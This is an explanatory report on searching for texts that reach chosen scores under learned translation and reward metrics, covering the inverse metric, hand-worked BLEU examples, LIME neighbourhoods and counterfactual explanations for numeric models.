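# Gradient-free search for inputs that reach target scores under learned evaluation metrics

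## Learned metrics and the problem of reaching a chosen score

An evaluation metric scores the quality of a generating system's output, such as a translation, an image or a chatbot's answer. Developers rely on metrics because human raters are too slow and expensive to use every time a system changes. A learned metric is a model trained on outputs that people have already rated or ranked, so that its scores agree with their judgments.

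Evaluation normally starts with a text and then scores it. In gradient-free search, a researcher instead picks a score, submits candidate inputs to the metric until one receives that score, and then examines that input. The result can be unsurprising, such as a slightly worse translation with a slightly lower score, or alarming, such as nonsense with an excellent score. Distinguishing a fault in the metric from a fault in the search takes some care.

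### From counting words to predicting ratings

Most of the vocabulary comes from machine translation. The source is the text to translate, the reference is a human translation of it, and the hypothesis is the translation that the metric scores. BLEU, which dates from 2002 and was the field's default for years, involves no training. It compares the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in the hypothesis and reference. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe it as n-gram precision weighted by a brevity penalty.

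BLEU compares wording literally. In a sample pair from *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), the reference reads "It was like having felt a draught from a grave", and the hypothesis differs only in the spelling "draft". The hypothesis matches nine of the ten single words, seven of the nine two-word sequences, five of the eight three-word sequences and three of the seven four-word sequences. BLEU takes the geometric mean of those fractions, so the spelling variant alone lowers the score from 1 to about 0.66. A good paraphrase in entirely different words would score close to zero.

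BLEURT and COMET, both from 2020, replace the count with a predicted human rating. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) starts from BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors. It feeds BERT the reference and the hypothesis together, takes the single vector v that summarises the pair, and computes a score ŷ = Wv + b. Training adjusts W, b and BERT's weights to reduce the average squared gap between ŷ and the human rating y. A few thousand rated pairs can be enough for this step because an earlier round of training uses about 6.5 million synthetic pairs, which Sellam and colleagues made by paraphrasing Wikipedia sentences, replacing words in them or deleting words. On the 2017 ratings from WMT, the annual machine translation conference whose shared tasks supply most public ratings, BLEURT's scores had an average correlation of 0.818 with the human ratings, compared with 0.475 for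 sentence-level BLEU.

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) adds the source as a third input and can be trained in two ways. The Estimator model regresses on ratings, much as BLEURT does. The Translation Ranking model needs only pairs of hypotheses for the same source in which raters ranked one above the other. In vector space, training moves the better hypothesis closer to the source and the reference than the worse one, by at least a fixed margin. The model scores a new hypothesis as 1/(1 + f), where f is the harmonic mean of its distances to the source and the reference.

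Some ratings are direct assessments, which are single numbers from 0 to 100, mostly from non-experts. Others follow a scheme called MQM, in which professional translators mark individual errors. The penalty is generally 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Juraska and colleagues built MetricX-25, Google's 2025 metric, by fine-tuning the open-weight language model Gemma 3 first on direct assessments and then on a mixture of both kinds of rating.

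MetricX-25 also works with or without a reference. A reference-free metric scores the hypothesis against the source alone, which is harder but doesn't require a human translation. COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET, is the reference-free metric that appears most often in this literature. Without a reference, a search has no ready-made way to reach the top of the scale, whereas copying a reference gets a perfect BLEU score.

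Reward models are also learned metrics. A reward model scores a language model's answer to a prompt without using a reference answer. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Standard training then minimises −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, R the reward model's score and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 7 to every score for a prompt leaves it unchanged, and a reward of zero has no meaning in itself. Developers then use the scores to train the language model, so the reward model's mistakes can spread to it. A language model prompted to return a rating (a "judge") also counts as a learned metric, even if nobody has trained it on ratings for that purpose.

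### What agreement with raters leaves open

Researchers usually test a metric by collecting outputs from about twenty translation systems, having people rate them, and measuring how well the metric's scores correlate with the ratings. A high correlation is evidence only about outputs like these, because texts that none of the systems would produce are usually missing from both the test data and the training data. Sellam and colleagues discuss a mild form of this problem, in which a metric fitted to ratings from 2015 may fail to separate the best systems of 2019 because translation systems have improved. A search for unusual inputs moves much further from the training data than those four years of improvement do.

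*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the 2022 COMET model on empty, unrelated and wrong-language translations. English–German translations from a real system averaged 0.837 on its scale from 0 to 1. Empty strings averaged 0.335, fluent German sentences unrelated to the source 0.373, and unrelated sentences with their words shuffled 0.244. An empty translation preserves no meaning and should always score 0, but its score varied with the source, and for 8 of 550 German–English sentences COMETKiwi scored the empty string above the real system's translation. Ukrainian text in place of a Russian translation averaged 0.797, against 0.853 for the actual Russian. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the scores for empty strings to COMET's training data, which probably contained no empty translations rated 0.

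In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned an English–German translation system to raise its BLEURT scores. BLEURT rose by 15%, but BLEU fell to almost zero and COMET fell far below zero. The system began to return the same garbled German hotel review for unrelated sources, 689 times in a test set of 3,003 sentences. That review gets a BLEURT score of 0.834 against the reference "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues changed the weights of a translation system rather than searching over inputs one at a time, but their result shows that a metric can correlate well with raters and still give a high score to garbled, unrelated text.

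Correlation with human ratings can mislead even on ordinary outputs. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes an English–German comparison in which the apparent agreement between metric and raters disappeared when one outlying system was removed.

Adding examples of known failures to a metric's training data helps with those failures. Juraska and colleagues add synthetic bad translations to MetricX-25's training data, including fluent but unrelated text and translations that omit or add material, because ordinary WMT data contain too few such examples. Lavie and colleagues report that on the hand-made challenge sets of 2025, metrics were still vulnerable to fluent, irrelevant content and gave unstable scores to very poor outputs. Challenge sets and synthetic errors cover only the failures their makers thought of, and search can look for others.

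### The objective

Write M for the metric, s for whatever stays fixed (the source, the reference or both; for a reward model, the prompt) and h for the text under search. The problem is to find the h that minimises

$$|t - M(s,h)| + \lambda \, d(h,h_0)$$

subject to any constraints the researcher imposes, such as a maximum length, correct grammar or a list of permitted synonyms. Here t is the target score and h₀ is the text from which the search starts. The function d measures how far h has moved from h₀, for instance by the number of changed words. The number λ, zero or more, is the price of that movement. The first term, the gap between the target and the score of the text found, is the residual.

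When λ = 0, the second term vanishes, and all texts with the target score are equally good, however little they resemble h₀. A positive λ penalizes distance from h₀. Suppose the target is 0.50, one candidate reaches it exactly with six changed words, and another scores 0.47 with one changed word. At λ = 0, the first is better. At λ = 0.01 per word, the second is better, because its objective value is 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04, compared with 0.06 for the first. The two are tied at λ = 0.006. A positive λ fits the idea of a counterfactual explanation, which *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) briefly defines as the closest input that receives a different prediction.

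The target can also be a range, a threshold or the highest attainable score. For a range from a to b, the first term becomes the distance to the range, which is zero anywhere inside it. For a threshold, the term is zero on the permitted side and grows on the other. Setting t above any score the metric can return makes the search maximize the score, because |t − M(s,h)| then falls by exactly as much as M(s,h) rises. Attacks on metrics mostly maximize the score or use a threshold.

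A residual above zero has several possible causes. The search may have failed to find a text that has the target score. If λ is above 0, the objective may have ranked a nearer text above one with the exact score, as in the example just given. Or there may be no permitted text with that score. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *INSTRUCTSCORE*, built a metric that lists up to five errors in a text and subtracts 1 for each minor error and 5 for each major one. Only twenty totals between 0 and −25 are possible. If the target is −23, the nearest possible totals are −21 and −25, so the residual will be at least 2 however long the search runs.

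### Moving through text without gradients

Black-box access means that the searcher can submit inputs and read scores but cannot see the metric's weights or gradients. (Leiter and colleagues use "black box" differently, for a model whose decisions people cannot follow.) COMET's weights are public, so treating it as a black box is optional, but doing so allows the same procedure to run on BLEU, which has no useful gradient, and on a commercial model available only through an interface.

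A gradient would also be of limited use on text. It gives the direction in which a tiny change to the input raises the score fastest. A pixel can change from 0.500 to 0.501, but the smallest edit to a sentence changes a whole character or word, and inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a forecast. Scores therefore move in jumps, and a search may find neighbours at 0.48 and 0.62 but nothing at 0.55.

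Trying every possible input is rarely feasible. In word replacement, a text of W words with T substitutes for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 variants (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*), which is about 7 × 10²⁰ for twenty words and ten substitutes. Scoring each variant takes one query to the metric, so a searcher works within a query budget, a maximum number of scores to request. *BufferSearch* (2023), a paper on attacks against text classifiers, writes this budget as Q_max and counts an attack as successful only if it finishes within that many queries.

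Four basic moves cover nearly all the methods in use.

Substitution replaces one piece of the text and keeps the change if the objective improves. The greedy form tries every replacement at every position, keeps the best, and repeats from the new text. Beam search keeps the best b texts each round instead of one. A version that uses less computation first ranks the words by how much removing each one changes the score, then tries replacements in that order.

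In selection from samples, a translation system or language model generates n texts, the metric scores them all, and the searcher keeps the one whose score is closest to the target, without editing it. If the generator almost never produces texts that score near the target, increasing n improves the result only slowly.

Recombination keeps a population of texts and splices together parts of the successful ones, as a genetic algorithm does. The spliced text may break a constraint that both parents satisfied. Yoo and colleagues found that the original code for two such methods did not check for this, so they added the check before making their comparisons.

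Enumeration scores every permitted input, which takes little compute when the constraints are tight. The twenty-word sentence above has only 19,200 variants with one or two changed words. Of these methods, only enumeration can prove that no permitted text reaches the target.

Using more queries raises the success rate, but large increases in queries bring modest gains. Yoo and colleagues compared several search methods against a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, allowing the same substitutions in each. Greedy search with a word ranking fooled the classifier in 33.2% of cases with an average of 187 queries. Plain greedy search reached 39.5% with 810 queries, beam search with b = 8 reached 42.7% with 5,546, and particle swarm optimisation, a population method, reached 47.2% with 20,279. A failed greedy attack on that classifier is therefore weak evidence that no successful text exists. Yoo and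 colleagues also object to papers that introduce a new algorithm and looser constraints together, because the reader cannot tell which of the two raised the success rate. Claims that one metric is harder to fool than another have the same problem unless both metrics were tested with the same permitted edits and the same query limit.

### Score scales and level sets

The meaning of a target score such as 0.8 depends on the metric. COMET's 2022 model returns values from 0 to 1, with higher values better. MetricX-25 predicts MQM error points, so lower is better, and long texts can score above 25. Leiter and colleagues note that BERTScore, which compares word vectors, typically gives scores in a narrow range, so 0.74 may well be a poor score. They were replying to researchers who distrusted the metric because it gave nonsense a score of 0.74.

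Rescaling one metric to match another does not solve this problem. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) found that a metric and human raters agree on the better of two translation systems 80% of the time when the systems differ by 2.34 points for BLEU or 0.56 for COMET's 2022 model, with COMET scores written out of 100. BLEU does not reach 90% agreement at any difference, so no conversion exists at that level. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) concludes that one cannot assume the same metric has equal scales in different language pairs. Zouhar and colleagues also got different scores, 0.911 and 0.862, when they ran the same COMET weights on one set of English–Chinese translations under two versions of the package. A residual of 0.001 is therefore meaningful only for the exact installation that produced it, and comparing residuals between metrics requires a common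 reference, such as the spread of each metric's scores on ordinary outputs.

A level set of a metric is the set of all inputs that receive the same score. Some level sets are large by design. Under Xu and colleagues' metric, a text with five minor errors and a text with one major error both get −5, and under BLEU every hypothesis that shares no word with the reference gets 0. Finely graded metrics also have large level sets. A score stored as a 32-bit number can take at most about 4.3 billion values, and the twenty-word sentence above has 7 × 10²⁰ variants, so on average more than a hundred billion variants share each value. An "inverse" of the metric, a procedure that takes a score and returns a text, therefore returns only one member of a level set and is not an inverse in the mathematical sense.

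The search affects which of the texts with the target score is returned as much as the metric does. A substitution search tends to return texts that resemble its starting point, and a sampling search tends to return texts its generator is likely to produce. Yan and colleagues traced their hotel review to the translation system's training corpus, which contains many real hotel reviews. Many other irrelevant strings presumably score about 0.83 on BLEURT against the same reference, and a system trained on parliamentary debates might have produced one of those instead.

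## The inverse metric: sentences at chosen BLEU and BLEURT scores

In their 2022 paper on explainable metrics, Leiter and colleagues proposed running a metric M in reverse. Their inverse metric takes a source or reference s and a score t, and returns a text h for which M(s,h) = t. They listed it among ideas for future work and tried it on one pair of English sentences, with six target scores for BLEU and six for BLEURT.

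No later work appears to build on the inverse metric by name. Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues rewrote the paper as *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (2023), and Leiter and colleagues published the rewritten version in a journal in 2024. It leaves out the inverse metric and the trial. According to a footnote, the older version has several experiments of its own, while the newer one concentrates on surveying other people's methods. The trial is still a useful first case because it is small enough to check by hand, and because several of its results seem to show facts about the metrics but come from failures of the search.

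### A mask of integers

The search starts from an existing hypothesis and changes it only by replacing tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It records the changes in a mask, a list with one integer for each token. An entry of k tells a language model to put its k-th likeliest replacement at that position. The search in the 2022 paper's Appendix A works as follows:

1. Start with a mask that leaves the hypothesis as it is.
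2. Make new masks from the current ones by changing each entry with probability p.
3. Turn each new mask into a sentence h*, visiting the positions in random order and taking each replacement from the language model's ranking.
4. Score each h* with the metric and compute |t − M(s,h*)|.
5. Keep the b masks with the smallest values and return to step 2.
6. After x iterations, return the best sentence.

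The starting hypothesis in the trial is "My cat lives since 17 years.", which has seven tokens including the full stop. A mask entry of 0 leaves a word unchanged, and any other entry is the rank of its replacement. If the language model ranks "is" first and "was" second for the third position, the mask (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives "My cat is since 17 years." and (0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives "My cat was since 17 years." Higher entries select words that fit the sentence less well. When a mask changes several positions, the order of replacement matters because the language model ranks words for each position based on the words already at the others.

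The probability p controls how far the search moves in one iteration. A seven-token sentence gets 7p changes on average. At p = 0.1, the average is 0.7 changes, and about 48% of the new masks are identical to the old ones. At p = 0.5, the average is 3.5 changes, and a mask that had two good replacements will often lose at least one of them in the next iteration.

The number b works like the beam width in beam search. With b = 1, the search follows a single sentence and can get stuck when no new mask improves on it. A larger b also keeps sentences that are slightly further from the target but could become the closest after one more replacement. A larger b requires more queries per iteration and only helps if the b masks differ from each other.

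This is the general objective without its distance term (λ = 0). Small values of p and x keep the text fairly close to the starting hypothesis, but only as a side effect. If the search never undoes a replacement, ten iterations at p = 0.1 change about 65% of the tokens and twenty change about 88%.

The objective also has no term for grammar or meaning. *Search and Learning for Unsupervised Text Generation* (2023) describes similar local searches that paraphrase, shorten or simplify sentences. Those searches maximize the product of three scores, for fluency, similarity in meaning to the input, and the task itself (such as reading ease), so a sentence that does very badly on any of them gets a low product. The inverse metric relies on the language model's ranking to keep its sentences fluent and does not check their meaning. This suits a study of metrics, because a separate check on meaning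 would discard the sentences that the metric overrates.

### Six targets for each metric

The reference sentence was "My cat is old." BLEURT's scale has no fixed limits, so its targets can be negative. The residuals below are calculated from the targets and scores that Leiter and colleagues reported in 2022.

| BLEU target | Score found | Residual | BLEURT target | Score found | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
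| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.193 | 0.007 | −0.6 | −0.594 | 0.006 |
| 0.4 | 0.398 | 0.002 | −0.2 | −0.111 | 0.089 |
| 0.6 | 0.427 | 0.173 | 0.2 | 0.115 | 0.085 |
| 0.8 | 0.302 | 0.498 | 0.6 | −0.514 | 1.114 |
| 0.9 | 0.427 | 0.473 | 0.8 | −0.184 | 0.984 |

The search does well on low targets and badly on high ones. For the target 0.6, it returned the starting hypothesis itself, which scores −0.514. The search for the target 0.2 started from the same hypothesis and found a sentence that scores 0.115, which would have reduced the residual for 0.6 from 1.114 to 0.485. The search for 0.6 therefore missed at least one much better sentence within its reach, and its poor result doesn't show that replacement can't produce high-scoring sentences from this hypothesis.

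Other rows have the same problem. For the BLEURT target −0.2, the search returned a sentence that missed by 0.089, although the sentence it returned for the target 0.8 scored −0.184, which is only 0.016 from −0.2. For the BLEU target 0.8, it returned a sentence that scored 0.302, although it found sentences that scored 0.427 for the targets 0.6 and 0.9.

When every candidate scores below the target, the search maximizes the score. The BLEURT searches for 0.6 and 0.8 therefore ranked their candidates the same way, as did the BLEU searches for 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Unless the settings changed between searches, their results differ because of random choices in the search. The gap between −0.514 and −0.184 indicates how much results vary by chance between runs, rather than any difference between sentences that BLEURT would score at 0.6 and at 0.8.

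A simple fix is to store every sentence scored in any run and pick the answer to each target from the whole store. This takes no extra queries and would have improved at least four of the twelve results. It still wouldn't show how close the search could have come to each target, which is easy to work out by hand for BLEU but impossible for BLEURT.

### BLEU by hand

The standard BLEU formula, as *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016) gives it, applies to a whole test set, with the matches added up over all its sentences. A single short sentence often has no matching run of four words, which makes the geometric mean, and with it the entire score, zero. (The brevity penalty plays no part here, because none of the sentences below is shorter than the reference.) Programs that compute BLEU for single sentences commonly avoid this by smoothing. Add-one smoothing adds 1 to the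 number of matches and 1 to the number of possible matches, for pairs and longer runs but not for single words. A sentence of six tokens contains five pairs, four triples and three runs of four. If m₁ to m₄ are the numbers of matches, its smoothed score is

$$\left(\frac{m_1}{6}\cdot\frac{m_2+1}{6}\cdot\frac{m_3+1}{5}\cdot\frac{m_4+1}{4}\right)^{1/4}$$

This reproduces all the non-zero BLEU scores in the trial. The counts below are a reconstruction and do not come from the 2022 paper. The last two sentences and the BLEU scores calculated after the table do not come from the paper either, and the search did not return those two sentences.

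| Sentence | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Runs of four | Smoothed BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned for 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.193 |
| Returned for 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.302 |
| Returned for 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.398 |
| Returned for 0.6 and 0.9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.427 |
| "My cat is old now ." | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.639 |
| "My cat is old right now" | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.604 |

"My cat is old now ." is a good translation and has a residual of 0.039 for the target 0.6, compared with 0.173 for the sentence that the search returned. If the missing full stop is acceptable, "My cat is old right now" has a residual of only 0.004. So there are short, sensible sentences about this cat with BLEU scores near 0.6, but the search didn't find them.

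The printed scores fit sentences of six tokens, one fewer than the starting hypothesis, and none of the non-zero scores is possible with seven. This is unexpected because the method replaces tokens one for one, which should preserve their number, and Leiter and colleagues state this as a limit of the method. Perhaps the language model replaced a whole word with a fragment that then merged with its neighbour, or the program dropped a token when reassembling the sentence.

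The conclusion about the 0.6 target is the same at either length. At seven tokens, the denominators become 7, 7, 6 and 5, and the starting hypothesis scores 0.253. Replacing "lives" with "is" raises the score to 0.357. Replacing "since" with "old" as well gives "My cat is old 17 years .", which scores 0.535 and beats the returned sentence. The clumsy "My cat is old is old ." scores 0.607. The first two replacements each improve the score, so a search that keeps only improvements could follow this route if the right words came up.

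They probably didn't come up because the language model chooses replacements without using the source or the reference. It is likely to rank "about" or "almost" far above "old" after "My cat is", because "17 years" comes later in the sentence. Its ranking keeps the candidates readable but steers the search towards the wrong words when the BLEU target is high.

Length matters more for the targets 0.8 and 0.9. A seven-token sentence can score at most 0.672, by containing the whole reference in order plus two extra tokens. The maximum for six tokens is 0.803, within 0.004 of the 0.8 target, and the reference followed by a second full stop reaches it. Neither length can reach 0.9. The residual for that target is 0.473, of which 0.097 is unavoidable at six tokens and the remaining 0.376 is due to the search.

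Low targets are easier mainly because far more texts have low scores. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, 99.9% of all seven-token strings share no token with the reference and have a BLEU score of exactly 0. Only about one in 8 × 10²¹ reaches the maximum of 0.672. A search that draws words without regard to the reference will therefore find a string that scores 0 almost at once, but will almost never find one that scores 0.672.

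Enumerating the possible changes would have been a practical check on a sentence this short. With ten possible replacements at each of seven positions, there are 2,170 sentences with one or two changed tokens. With a hundred replacements there are 210,700, which is still few enough to score with BLEU. If "is" and "old" were among those replacements, the enumeration would find the sentence at 0.535. If they weren't, the list of permitted words was the obstacle, and a better search through it would not have helped.

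### Reading the returned sentences

Showing that a search failed requires a permitted text whose score is closer to the target than the returned text's score, regardless of the quality of either text. A metric fails when a text's score does not match its quality, and someone has to read the text to detect this. A residual near zero rules out a search failure for that target, but not a metric failure.

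Leiter and colleagues drew a conclusion about each metric from the sentences their search returned. They observed that BLEU rewards a sentence unrelated to the reference. The BLEU calculation supports this regardless of which sentence the search found. "My cat is very loud ." scores 0.427, while the starting hypothesis, which is at least about the cat's age, scores 0.253. Changing "loud" to "old" corrects the meaning but adds only 0.058. BLEU counts matching words, and "My cat is" supplies most of the available matches regardless of what follows.

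But the size of the reward in this trial depends on the smoothing. Neither the starting hypothesis nor any sentence that the search returned for BLEU shares a run of four tokens with the reference, so without smoothing they would all score 0. A different smoothing rule would score the same sentences differently and might lead the search to different ones. The observation that BLEU overrates chance overlap is sound, but the particular scores are specific to one version of sentence-level BLEU.

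Their conclusion about BLEURT is harder to assess. BLEURT gave a higher score to a sentence in which the cat "dates back two generations" than to the starting hypothesis, and Leiter and colleagues object that the phrase is unnatural. It is, but so is the starting hypothesis, "My cat lives since 17 years", which reads like a word-for-word translation from German. The reference describes the cat only as old. "Dates back two generations" conveys great age in a bizarre way, and "lives since 17 years" conveys it only to a reader who knows how long cats live. A human rater would probably still prefer "lives since 17 years", though perhaps not by much, and the trial has no human ratings to check this. The odd result deserves a larger test.

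A single sentence pair is enough to prove that BLEU can rank an irrelevant sentence above a relevant one. One pair is very weak evidence that BLEURT prefers unnatural phrasing, because that claim is about how often BLEURT does so. Even if Leiter and colleagues had drawn their pair at random, seeing the preference in a single trial would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 5%.

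*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) describes translation systems trained to raise their BLEURT scores. This training lowered their BLEU scores on all three major datasets. The researchers then read translations for which BLEURT had risen by at least 0.3 and smoothed BLEU had fallen by at least 3%. In most cases the new system used words closer in meaning to the reference, and in some it improved the word order or covered more of the content. The researchers also found pairs of translations of almost equal quality with very different BLEURT scores, and linked some of these differences to rare words. So a large rise in BLEURT usually reflected a better translation. The sentence about generations may be an exception, but we can't tell from the trial how common exceptions are.

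It is also hard to judge how good a BLEURT score of 0.115 is. *Learning to Substitute Words with Model-based Score Ranking* (2025) addresses this problem for BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability that the language model BART assigns to it, given another text. Since there is no agreed threshold for a good BARTScore, the method uses a model to generate many substitutes for a word, scores them all, and calculates the share of the others that a given substitute beats. The inverse metric could do the same without extra scoring, because its search already scores many candidates. If the sentence at 0.115 beat 99% of the candidates, then 0.2 was close to the limit of what this search could reach, but if it beat only 60%, the search had made little progress.

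To show which scores go with which levels of quality, Lo, Larkin and Knowles (2023) instead collected low- and medium-quality output from real translation systems on the same WMT test set that the year's best systems translated. Their collection contains the translations that a user is likely to see at a given score. A search can return much stranger text with the same score, so it is better for finding faults but worse for explaining what the score usually means.

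### Feeding the neighbourhood to LIME

Leiter and colleagues had a further use in mind for the sentences that such a search scores. They proposed giving these neighbourhoods to LIME, a 2016 method that explains a single output of any model. LIME alters the input in many ways, records the model's output for each version, and fits a simple linear model to the results. For a sentence of n tokens it looks for weights w that minimise

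$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Bigl(M(s,z) - w_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i z_i\Bigr)^2$$

where z runs over the altered sentences, zᵢ is 1 if token i is still the original and 0 if not, and π(z) gives more influence to sentences closer to the original. The weight wᵢ then estimates how much token i contributes to the score.

LIME usually alters a text by deleting words, which produces broken sentences that may never have appeared in a metric's training data. Replacing words with a language model's suggestions produces more natural text, but LIME only records whether a token has changed, and the effect of a change depends on the new word. In the seven-token example, replacing "lives" with "is" raises BLEU from 0.253 to 0.357, while replacing it with "was" leaves BLEU unchanged. LIME would treat both as "'lives' is absent", and the weight for "lives" would depend on how often the language model proposed each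 word.

How the search selects sentences makes this worse. A search for a high score keeps the sentences with "is" and drops those with "was", so the remaining sentences would suggest that removing "lives" always helps. A search for a low score would suggest the opposite for other words. Anyone who tries this should give LIME all the candidates that the search scored or, better, a random sample chosen without regard to score.

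A linear model also can't represent replacements that work together. Changing "since" to "old" adds about 0.02 to the BLEU score of the original sentence, but about 0.18 when "is" comes before it. Any single weight for "since" will therefore be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

In the rewritten paper, Leiter and colleagues are cautious about such explanations in general. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately shows how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces its audience. In two shared tasks, teams had to identify the words responsible for a translation's score. LIME and the related method SHAP agreed with human error marks to some degree, but methods with access to the metric's internals did better. These tests measured only plausibility. Each sentence in a neighbourhood, together with its score, is a fact about the metric's behaviour, but the linear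 summary of those scores may not be faithful.

They also point out that word-level scores can't mark a missing word, such as an article that a system leaves out when translating from Russian into German. The mask search has the same weakness as long as it keeps the number of tokens fixed, because it never produces the sentence with the article added and so can't measure how much the omission lowers the score.

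### Related searches

The rewritten paper does not replace the inverse metric. Its closest suggestion is to swap single words in a translation and compare the scores. In its example, a system translates "Things became complicated" into German with "bekamen" (received) instead of "wurden" (became). One altered version uses "wurden" and another uses a different wrong verb, and a user could infer a weakness in the metric from their scores. Leiter and colleagues consider it an open question whether such explanations of single sentences are informative. They also note that most tests of metrics use predefined kinds of error, and suggest automatic attacks to avoid this limitation. The 2022 paper had already tried such attacks in a separate experiment.

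The search for high BLEU scores predates the inverse metric. Yan and colleagues cite *Climbing Mont BLEU*, a 2016 paper by Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann on "the strange world of reachable high-BLEU translations". The most similar later work is a genetic algorithm by Jon and Bojar (2024), which produces translations with serious, deliberately introduced errors that still score very well under a metric chosen beforehand. It aims only for high scores, whereas the inverse metric can also target mediocre ones.

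## Counterfactual explanations for models that output a number

An inverse metric returns a text with a chosen score, however far that text is from the original. A counterfactual explanation also starts from a chosen output, but the input it describes has to stay close to the original. The idea comes from automated decisions about people. For example, if a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, the explanation might be that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using such statements to explain a decision without describing the inside of the model. A person could use them to understand the decision, contest it or get a better one next time.

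Wachter and colleagues defined counterfactual explanations for scores, though most later work deals with classes such as "loan" and "no loan". Their explanation gives the original score, the input values that produced it, and a set of changed values that would have produced a different score. Ideally, the change is as small as possible.

### A squared gap plus a distance

Let f be the model, x the original input and y′ the target output. The search looks for the input x′ that minimises

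$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

where d measures how far x′ is from x. Here λ multiplies the gap. In the general objective for target-score search, |t − M(s,h)| + λd(h,h₀), it multiplies the distance, so a large λ has the opposite effect. Both conventions are in use. Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023), in *Explaining Black-Box Models Through Counterfactuals*, restate Wachter and colleagues' objective with λ on the distance.

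Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, then raise λ and solve again until f(x′) is close enough to y′. A model with one input shows why λ has to rise. Let f(x) = x, and suppose the search starts at 0, the target is 1 and the distance is |x′|. For any λ above 0.5, the minimiser is x′ = 1 − 1/(2λ), so the output is 0.9 at λ = 5 and 0.99 at λ = 50. No finite λ makes the output exactly 1, because very near the target a further step adds more distance than it saves in weighted squared error. In Wachter and colleagues' experiment on diabetes risk, the target was 0.5 and the three explanations they print all score 0.51.

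They minimise the objective with a gradient method, but evaluating it takes only the model's outputs, so a gradient-free search can use it too.

The results depend heavily on d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, with 0 as the average prediction. They then asked what would have to change for a student to get a prediction of 0. With ordinary squared distance, a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48.0 would have needed a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Squared distance treats one grade point and one exam point as equally large, although grade averages vary much less. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend

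$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of variable k, a measure of how much it typically varies in the data. Absolute differences also favour changing a few variables a lot over changing all of them a little. With this distance, the same student keeps the 3.7 and needs an exam score of 32.4. For the two black students among the five examples, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race.

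The network took race as an input of 0 or 1, but an unrestricted search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues solved this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result. Text has the same problem at every position.

### The effect of λ on three sentences

Three sentences from the trial of the inverse metric show how the answer depends on λ. The BLEURT scores come from Leiter and colleagues, while the distances and objective values were calculated for this report. The target score is 0.2, and d is the number of changed words. The last three columns give the value of Wachter and colleagues' objective.

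| Sentence | BLEURT score | Changed words | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My cat lives since 17 years ." (original) | −0.514 | 0 | 2.55 | 5.10 | 10.20 |
| "My cat has aged ten years ." | −0.111 | 3 | 3.48 | 3.97 | 4.93 |
| "My cat dates back two generations ." | 0.115 | 4 | 4.04 | 4.07 | 4.14 |

At λ = 5 the best choice is to leave the sentence alone, at λ = 10 it is "has aged ten years", and at λ = 20 it is "dates back two generations". The best choice changes at λ values of about 7.3 and 11.2. Each sentence's BLEURT score is the same at every λ, so which one is published as "the" counterfactual depends on the choice of λ.

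If the gap is not squared, "has aged ten years" is never the best choice. Its three changes close the gap by an average of 0.134 per word, while the four changes in "dates back two generations" close it by 0.157 per word. Any penalty per word low enough to make three changes worthwhile makes four changes better still. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so an edit that closes only part of the gap can be the best choice. A researcher who wants to see all the trade-offs can leave out λ and list the closest score found for each number of changed words.

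### What makes a good counterfactual

The basic standard is validity, which means that the new input really does receive the desired output. For a classifier this is a yes-or-no matter. For a number, someone has to choose a tolerance. Asking only for a different output doesn't work, because almost any edit changes a score in some decimal place. As Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*, point out, the resulting counterfactual can be so similar to the original that it is uninformative. (A reward model's preference between two answers is a yes-or-no output again, so counterfactuals for preferences avoid this problem.)

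For a classifier, the closest counterfactual is the nearest input that falls in a different class. A metric has no class boundaries, so the closest counterfactual is defined only once a target score is chosen. Raising the score by 0.05 may require changing one word, while raising it by 0.3 may require changing six.

A plausible counterfactual is one that could occur in reality, which rules out a grade average of −1.6. Wachter and colleagues consider plausibility at least as important as closeness. For text, a plausible counterfactual is a sentence that someone might write. A translator who wants to improve a sentence needs plausible suggestions, but a researcher looking for a metric's faults may not want this restriction.

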